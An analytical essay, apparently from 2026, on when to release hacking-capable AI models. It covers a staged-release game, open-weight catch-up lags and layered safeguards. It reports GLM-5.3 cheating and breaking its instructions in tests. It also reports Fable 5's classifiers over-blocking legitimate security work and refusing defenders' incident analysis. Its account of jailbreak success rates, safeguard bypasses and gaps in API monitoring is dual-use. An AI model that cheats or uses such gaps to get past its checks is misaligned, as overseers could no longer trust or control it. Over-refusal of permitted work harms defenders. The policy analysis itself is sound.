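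Limiting the attacker to Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview raises welfare from −13.22 to −9.47, cutting the defender's losses by 28%, and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. An embargo does badly because it has all the drawbacks of delay without creating any gap in capability between the two sides.

Landolt and colleagues then tested how much the result depends on the exact rates. For each step from one model to the next, they randomly drew 150 sets of rates around their estimates and solved the game for a single flaw with each set.

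| New model (previous model) | Early access is best | Median window | Reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% of draws | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

Early access is best in 80 to 95% of draws. The share is lowest for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, probably because the two models are so similar that the newer one is no better in some draws.

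With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles from 12 weeks to 24, likely mainly because the defender can take only one action a week, so a second flaw has to wait. The 24-week window improves welfare by 3.48 over immediate release, and the developer loses 1.2 from the delay.

The doubling makes it hard to apply these numbers to real software. The game has at most three flaws, because the computation grows too quickly with more, but Mythos Preview found thousands. Many teams repair software in parallel, so the right window surely isn't a thousand times longer. But a small group of maintainers who receive 50 reports at once may be in a similar position to the defender in the game.

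### Comparison with the 63 days before Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, the safer public version, nine weeks later, on 9 June. That gap is shorter than the game's recommended 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two.

However, if Fable 5's safeguards worked well, the defenders' head start in hacking ability continued after the public release on 9 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and that Anthropic's chatbot passes them to another model, Opus 4.8. Unless they found a jailbreak, attackers who used Fable 5 got hacking help only from Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-level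 model. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards to future work, so in their game the attacker either has the new model or doesn't.

The window also had a less clear-cut start than in the game. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), many launch partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so on 2 June, only a week before Fable 5 came out (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

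Attackers also got access to newer models than Opus 4.6, as Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Mosk cites a US government evaluation in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Defenders therefore still had a clear lead at the end of May, though probably a smaller one than in April.

### Evidence from Project Glasswing

Mosk used public vulnerability records to measure the effect of this head start. Mosk compared 13 organisations that had early access, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, to see how much the difference between the two groups changed after the 13 organisations got the model.

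The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Most of this decline was in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already using before or when the flaws became public.

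The share fell because these organisations disclosed more vulnerabilities in total. Both before and after the launch, they disclosed about 6.5 a month that attackers exploited within three months. This is weaker support for early access than a drop in that number would be. Defenders may have reached the additional flaws before attackers could, or attackers might never have found them. Mosk prefers the first explanation but calls the decline only suggestive, partly because the treated group has just 13 organisations.

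The study also can't confirm the game's prediction of roughly a quarter fewer attacks, because Mosk's counts rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk also compares firms that had the model with firms that didn't. The release decision depends on a different comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to everyone in April, which nobody has observed.

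### Weak points in the argument

The weekly rates come from a panel of language models acting as experts, which read a summary of each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the game's authors, developed this method and tested it by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asking a panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average.

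Predicting a benchmark score is much easier than estimating how often a team with Mythos Preview will finish a patch in a given week, a rate nobody has measured. The panels were also overconfident. The ranges their members considered plausible contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The random draws in the release game use the disagreement between five such "experts" to measure uncertainty, so the figure of 80 to 95% is probably too high.

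Public records suggest that the patching rates are too optimistic. On the Mythos Preview rates, a defender needs about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch for a known flaw. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that the median time from report to fix at one large disclosure programme was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, with no noticeable improvement so far. At that pace, the defender would ship in about week 17 at the earliest and would no longer finish first, even against an attacker with Opus 4.6. The head start would still help, because it would delay the exploit by more than four weeks.

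Patching also matters in other models of the same problem. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repair as a queue with limited capacity and concludes that faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defence. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the slower of finding and patching flaws limits the defender, so speeding up the other may achieve little. Landolt and colleagues found that the rates for writing and testing patches affected attack success and welfare more than any other rate. A developer that gives defenders early access but no help with repairs may therefore achieve much less than the game predicts.

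The cost of delay is a bigger problem for the recommended number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no data on it, so they used made-up capability rates to find the range of costs where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, then chose 0.05 from that range. The finding that a medium-length window is best is therefore partly an assumption. The preference for some early access depends less on this choice, because it held at every delay cost they tried for Mythos Preview.

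A cost of 0.05 means a week's delay is a twentieth as bad as a week of attacks on one unpatched flaw. If the cost were above about 0.145, immediate release would be better than a 24-week window, although a shorter window might still be better than either. The formula counts only the developer's cost and leaves out what the public loses by waiting for a model with many uses besides hacking.

The game also assumes that both sides are looking for the same flaws. If they find different ones, the defender's patches do little to stop the attacker. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the flaws found by independent finders overlapped by under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years, but these measurements predate capable AI models. Two people who run the same model on the same code should find the same flaws more often than two researchers working without AI. Anthropic's reports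 of more frequent rediscovery suggest that this is already happening, but without a recent rate it is hard to say how much of a 63-day head start goes to flaws that attackers would have found.

The game also simplifies how people behave. Its attacker cares only about causing damage and never about its own costs, which overstates the harm from immediate release. Its defender sees exactly how far the attacker has got, and holds back a patch only when that reduces the damage, for example by giving the attacker less chance to reverse-engineer it. In the older disclosure model, by contrast, the software maker delays patches, to its customers' harm, unless it faces a deadline. A partner with open-ended early access might delay too, so an AI developer may do better to announce when early access will end.

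The game also has a single defender who represents everyone, but most real organisations are outside the partner group. In the game, welfare hardly changes when both sides have equal capability. This implies that early access neither helps nor harms those organisations much while attackers also lack the model.

Outside vendors may also benefit. Mosk found that after the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They apparently moved to software where they weren't competing with Mythos Preview. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

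### What would favour immediate release

A head start is worth less when the new model is only slightly better than what attackers already have. In the game, early access prevented 14% of attacks for the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, compared with 23% for Mythos Preview. A developer could reasonably release a minor update to everyone if delaying it would have serious drawbacks.

Much faster patching would also weaken the case for a head start. If defenders could both write and test a patch with a probability of about 0.7 a week, roughly double the current estimates, they would on average ship it as soon as an attacker with the same model had an exploit. Both sides could then get the model at the same time without the attacker finishing first on average. Models that become better at repair than at attack would help bring this about, but the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview went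 the other way.

The strongest reason to release immediately is that attackers can get equal capability elsewhere. Landolt and colleagues include no rival developers and no leaks. If attackers will have an equally capable model after R weeks, whether from a competitor, an open-weight release or a theft, the real head start is:

$$\min(W,R)$$

Waiting longer than R increases the harm from delay without protecting anyone. It also puts every defender outside the partner group in the situation shown in the last row of the race table, where the defender has Opus 4.6 and the attacker has Mythos Preview. The exploit is then ready six weeks before the patch, and the damage is higher than if everyone had the model. A leak to a few people is less serious than a public release by a rival, because a few people can attack only a limited number of targets. But the outsiders who used Mythos Preview through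 a contractor had access from the day it launched, so a developer can't assume that R is at least as long as its chosen window.

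## How soon rival and open-weight models catch up

A head start ends when attackers can use an adequate substitute for the restricted model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists three routes besides theft and a rival's release: building a substitute, copying the original's behaviour, and buying access through a middleman.

Rival closed models can arrive within weeks. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and did almost as well in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. But OpenAI still controlled access to GPT-5.5. Open-weight models usually take longer to arrive, but attackers can run them without being monitored, so their arrival date probably matters more for a staged release.

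### Which ability has to match

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how much the catch-up date depends on the ability being tested. The UK institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, less than four months after the first closed model had done so. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, all from partial credit, and ran arbitrary code on none of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on 20 on average. The network attack result suggests that the closed models' head start was nearly over in July, but the ExploitBench result suggests that it would last much longer.

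GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August, has a similar but smaller imbalance. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0%. The ExploitBench gap matters more to an attacker who needs a working exploit.

That gap can close quickly, though. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. KrASIA notes that Z.ai more than doubled that score without changing the base model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training. All of the improvement came from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks.

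Some scores may also overstate the model's abilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in other tests.

### Pointing a weaker model at the right code

A model that can't find a flaw unaided may still recognise or exploit it once shown where to look, and a published patch reveals where the flaw is. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which covers flaws that already have a patch (N-days), Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and full attack chains from 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, could also build exploits, though fewer. Attackers who work from patches may therefore have an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview well before attackers who want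 zero-days, flaws that have no patch yet.

Searching a whole program is harder because most code is sound. Suppose that one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that a model recognises 80% of the flawed functions but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented.) If someone shows the model the flawed function, it will usually succeed. If it searches everything, the share of its warnings that are real is:

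$$\frac{0.001\times 0.8}{0.001\times 0.8+0.999\times 0.05}\approx 1.6\%$$

Someone then has to check about 60 warnings for each real flaw. A stronger model raises fewer false alarms and can test its own warnings by writing an exploit. So a small model's success in finding a famous flaw in a short extract of code is weak evidence that it would have found the flaw first.

Good tools can make up part of the difference between an available model and a restricted one. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep had AI systems look for flaws that let users open other people's records. Semgrep scored them by F1, which combines the share of real flaws a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 37% and 28% for two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool, but Semgrep's purpose-built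 pipeline scored 53 to 61%. An attacker who can build such a pipeline doesn't need to wait for a model as good as the restricted one.

### The measured lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is AISI's most detailed comparison. It tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models with about the same results. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matches it.

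AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, allowing five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the main range, it averaged the results of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

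The table adds two later measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses three new ranges with stronger defences.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI short tasks | 4 months |
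| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI ranges | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Closed frontier of the time | Epoch AI index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's new ranges | About 5 months |

AISI treats its July range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it had only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. AISI warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

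*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has since completed one of the ranges, a small corporate network, in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 completed it in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These counts are too small to rank the two models, and as in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders.

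Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra has. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one would match Astra between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Anthropic says its head start ended with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in defending its own restricted release, but the five-month gap falls within AISI's range.

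### What a run costs and who can do one

AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress, less than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for hacking. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if the model fails by chance, not if it is unable to complete one of the steps.

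AISI therefore also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. It estimated that each successful network attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, so the expense will rarely deter a criminal who has a target worth attacking.

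Hardware and skill are bigger obstacles. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to Commey, so many people who can download it can't run it themselves. They can rent a hosted copy, but then the host could notice what they are doing. AISI's ranges also start with the attacker already inside the network, while a real attacker has to break in first.

Safeguards are a much smaller obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even if GLM-5.3's safeguards had blocked every attempt, they would have offered little protection, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

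### Copying as a route to catching up

Distillation, or training one model on another model's answers, may let a developer catch up for much less than the original cost. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond. Opus 4.8 had been public for only about three weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so Opus 4.8 probably wasn't the main source of GLM-5.2's abilities.

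Distillation also fits Kimi K3's mixed results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation passed on general skill but not the ability to write exploits. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is quoted in Lawfare doubting that distillation can explain K3's performance, even though OpenAI would have more reason to say that it can.

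If competitors catch up by training on a model's answers, restricting access to the model lengthens its lead. But this protection is limited, because a lab that trains a good enough coding model may end up with a hacking model without copying anyone. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes the model's cyber ability to larger-scale post-training and says the ability developed faster than the company expected. Moonshot found much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

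### Whom withholding delays

Whether withholding a model is worthwhile depends not only on the lag between release dates but also on how soon different groups get substitutes. Commey models three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who actively look for substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and the many ordinary defenders who aren't among the developer's partners.

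While the model is restricted, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year and ordinary defenders at λ_D, so the average wait for each group is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrations rather than estimates, are 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders. They give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that group, an immediate open release therefore adds, on average:

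$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

With q = 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to the attackers' ability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. Withholding the model therefore holds back the defenders more, because more of the attackers would have found an equivalent anyway. This is true whenever the model is equally useful to both groups and attackers find substitutes faster. If defenders find substitutes faster instead, with λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds 0.82 to the attackers' ability and only 0.22 to the defenders'. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

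Opportunistic attackers are the main reason not to stop there. Their λ is close to zero, so releasing the model gives them almost its full value. The case for withholding it depends heavily on how many of these attackers there are and how much damage they would do.

Commey then compares permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and immediate open release with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations that assumed the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those that assumed the most.

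The 43.6% depends on the ranges Commey assumed, so it is not the probability that open release is right. When Commey widened those ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open release at 33.4%. The model also treats all hosted access as one option, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic face a choice between a partner-only release and a public service with safeguards.

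To decide a real case, a developer would need six measurements that nobody yet has:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long ordinary defenders take, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into protection that is in place and works
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
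- how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and whether the model is more productive in attack or defence
- how often safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how quickly those defenders can get an exception

The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the last item. The company's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Safeguards hindered the defenders here, though a single case doesn't show how common this is.

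### The argument over open-weight releases

Some people think withholding models achieves little because rival and open-weight models catch up so quickly. Lawfare argued in June that open models were already extremely useful for organising attacks, and agreed with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it was too late to keep these abilities from malicious actors. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also wants the debate to move on from denying attackers the best models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes an argument about fairness, wanting advanced defensive tools to be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to organisations chosen by a few closed-model companies.

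Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, went further in early October, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. By then, GLM-5.3, a model roughly as capable as Mythos, had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that the word "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period. Lambert thinks technology companies have had to work much harder, but public infrastructure has not failed. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users, but an attacker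 would still have to get people to visit it.

Lambert is probably right that some of the April warnings were exaggerated. But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 are weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done. By the time Z.ai published the weights, Project Glasswing partners had been working for months and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before most of that work was done, so the head start that Lambert considers unnecessary may partly explain the calm. A month is also a short time for criminals to build tools around a new model and for victims to notice attacks.

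Critics of withholding are right that a restriction stops protecting people from skilled attackers soon after open-weight models catch up. Neither side has good evidence on how many attackers would misuse an easy-to-use public service but lack the skill or hardware to use an open-weight model.

### What a developer can do before publishing weights

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can no longer monitor, repair or recall that copy. If the developer later publishes a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one. The developer therefore has to take precautions before releasing the weights.

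One option is to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Two weeks is enough to catch a serious problem with the AI model, but far less than the time needed to find and patch a single software flaw, which is about ten weeks in Landolt and colleagues' model.

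Developers can also remove some of the ability before release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploits for recent flaws, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but 81% is still very high, and AISI found the released model level with Mythos 5. Someone with the weights could also train some of the missing skill back in.

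Moonshot also times its open-weight releases to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models have safeguards, so an open model with less raw ability can still give an attacker more usable help than a closed model that refuses.

### From a lag to the length of a restricted stage

A developer can use the lag to estimate what a restricted stage will achieve. Commey gives the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the stage ends:

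$$P=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is the length of the stage in years and μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into protection. A five-month lag gives a λ_S of 2.4 per year. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5 per year, or about 21 weeks on average. This is close to the 19 weeks that Landolt and colleagues' rates imply for finding a flaw and installing the fix on every machine. The table applies the formula to these values and to defenders who work twice as fast.

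| Length of restricted stage | Protection takes 21 weeks on average | Protection takes 10 weeks on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 29% | 49% |
| 12 weeks | 35% | 55% |
| 24 weeks | 46% | 65% |
| No end date | 51% | 68% |

Extending the stage from 12 weeks to 24 raises the chance from 35% to 46%, and extending it further adds little. If the stage stays at 12 weeks but defenders work twice as fast, the chance rises to 55%. The formula somewhat underestimates the chance for short stages, because it assumes a substitute is as likely to appear in the first week as in the twentieth. If a substitute reliably took five months to appear, a 12-week stage would succeed 44% of the time with the slower defenders, and continuing beyond week 22 would gain nothing.

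The lag also limits how late partners can report a flaw and still have it fixed in time. If a fix takes Lbath and colleagues' median of 96 to 119 days, a four-month lag gives partners only the first 3 to 26 days to report a flaw. A seven-month lag gives them until about day 94 to 117. A developer that expects a short lag should therefore give many defenders access on the first day and help them with repairs, since partners who join in the third month will mostly be too late.

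Setting a fixed date for wider release is risky because the estimated lag ranges from four to seven months and one round of post-training can double an exploit score. The developer could plan for the shorter lag and test each major open-weight release on the ability it is withholding. If an open model matches that ability early, continued restriction mainly holds back opportunistic attackers, and the developer has to weigh that benefit against the delay for defenders who still lack access.

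## Releasing to everyone and repairing afterwards

If a developer gives everyone the model at once, no defender has to wait for it. People who argue for this usually want some precautions. They want users to have the model's full capabilities for cyber work while the developer watches for abuse. The public releases of 2026 instead blocked much of that work in advance.

### The case for wide release

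The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that frontier cyber abilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also objected to keeping capable models for "a chosen few".

Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. This advantage is largest for new code. If a company finds a flaw before shipping the product, nobody has to disclose anything or install a patch. For software already in use, defenders still need to get a fix written and installed, and Lbath and colleagues found that repairs are not getting faster. Giving the model to more defenders would probably uncover more flaws in this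 software without getting them fixed faster.

Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain than attackers. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so a better model adds little, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. This is plausible for the best attackers, but it leaves out people who want to attack but can't yet. In Commey's model, those opportunistic attackers are the main reason to withhold anything.

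Saxe argues that attackers are slow to adopt AI, noting that models have been good at social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) for a few years without transforming attackers' operations. I expect exploits to be different, because many criminals could already write a convincing email but very few could write a working attack on a hardened browser.

The argument about small defenders is stronger. A large bank may become a partner and get the full model, while a two-person security firm gets only the public version. CovertSwarm, which tests its clients' security by attacking them, makes this complaint from experience in *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had said that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and CovertSwarm replied, "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports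 that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models generally. Despite Altman's objection, OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

Supporters of wide release can also argue that real use exposes weaknesses that tests miss. Anthropic says that it, government testers and private companies spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch on 9 June 2026. Three days after the launch, the US government knew of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The bypass was minor, but Anthropic still had to build a new classifier to block it. However, a developer can find such weaknesses without offering exploit writing to everyone, because outsiders will also try to get past strict safeguards.

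### Whether attackers avoid public models

Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them, and to use open-weight models instead. Many attackers have used closed models anyway.

Dataconomy's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that had broken its rules. These included scams, covert influence operations and government efforts to control populations, so only some were hacking groups. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its public coding tool, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

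Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse in the months before September 2026, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of the attackers had stolen business customers' credentials, presumably because they thought the closed model was worth having. A stolen account also helps attackers evade the monitoring that Saxe relies on, because their requests seem to come from a trusted customer.

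These reports cover only the misuse that developers noticed. Nobody can count the attackers who moved to open-weight models on their own machines, so the reports can't show what share of attackers Saxe's claim is true for.

Saxe has better support for the claim that the damage had been limited by July. Saxe thinks threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggest that AI was mostly helping attackers do things they already did, especially reconnaissance and social engineering. But for the last few months of that period, developers had restricted the strongest hacking models or put them behind safeguards, so the absence of a crisis is only weak evidence about what would happen if a developer released such a model without those limits.

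### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards because each one fails in some cases. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to prevent three kinds of disaster: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a breach of the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

The first safeguard is refusal training. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks that other models had written to attack earlier GPT models. With no other safeguards running, Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

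Attackers can try again, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For Astra, p is 0.085 on this test, which gives an attacker a 59% chance of success within 10 attempts and 93% within 30. Against Sol, an attacker reaches 93% within five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and most attackers are probably worse at this than OpenAI's attacking models. Still, the calculation suggests that better refusals mainly slow a persistent attacker down.

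The next layer is a set of classifiers outside the model. At OpenAI, a fast classifier screens every conversation and passes anything related to cyber or biological risks to a slower reasoning model, which compares it with the company's policy and can block the response. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. If the monitor detects signs that harmful output is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a similar design, in which a probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags.

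Suppose the classifiers miss 5% (an invented figure) of the prompts that get past Astra's refusals. Each attempt then succeeds about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds falls from 93% to 12%. This assumes the two layers fail independently. A request that looks enough like routine debugging to get past the model's refusals may well get past the classifiers too, and the second layer would then add much less.

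Classifiers also block legitimate work, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then unlocks only requests within this margin, and an attacker needs a much better one to reach the dangerous abilities. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

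Sending risky requests to a weaker model reduces some of that frustration. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, and the user is notified. This is usually more useful than a refusal. But it withholds only the abilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8, which has some hacking ability too. As the fallback model gets stronger, rerouting protects people less unless the developer also gives that model strict safeguards.

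A developer can also set stricter limits for suspicious accounts. If OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses), including many it would normally accept, and the monitors look at more of the account's activity. OpenAI can then be more lenient with everyone else. But an attacker with a new or stolen account starts with a clean record, and can spread an attack over several accounts so that none looks suspicious.

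Monitoring of tool use is meant to catch a different problem, the model doing something the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's monitor reads Astra's written reasoning alongside its actions and can pause or end a conversation. It runs while Astra works, so Astra can do some damage before the monitor stops it. Coverage is also weaker for some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, where the monitor checks each request separately and can't connect them or pause the task.

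OpenAI may review, restrict or suspend an account that repeatedly tries to build exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale, and may ban it as a last resort. This makes the other layers more effective by limiting the number of attempts. In the example above, closing the account after five attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success from 12% to about 2%, unless the attacker could easily open another. OpenAI admits that enforcement against accounts is imprecise and may affect defenders. A ban could also cut off every customer of an app that uses a single API account, so OpenAI lets such apps attach an identifier to each end user.

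OpenAI's ordinary production safeguards were off during the test in which the Hugging Face break-in happened. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes these safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is some evidence that the layers of safeguards work together, although OpenAI already knew how the attack had gone when it ran the later tests.

### Monitoring and customers' privacy

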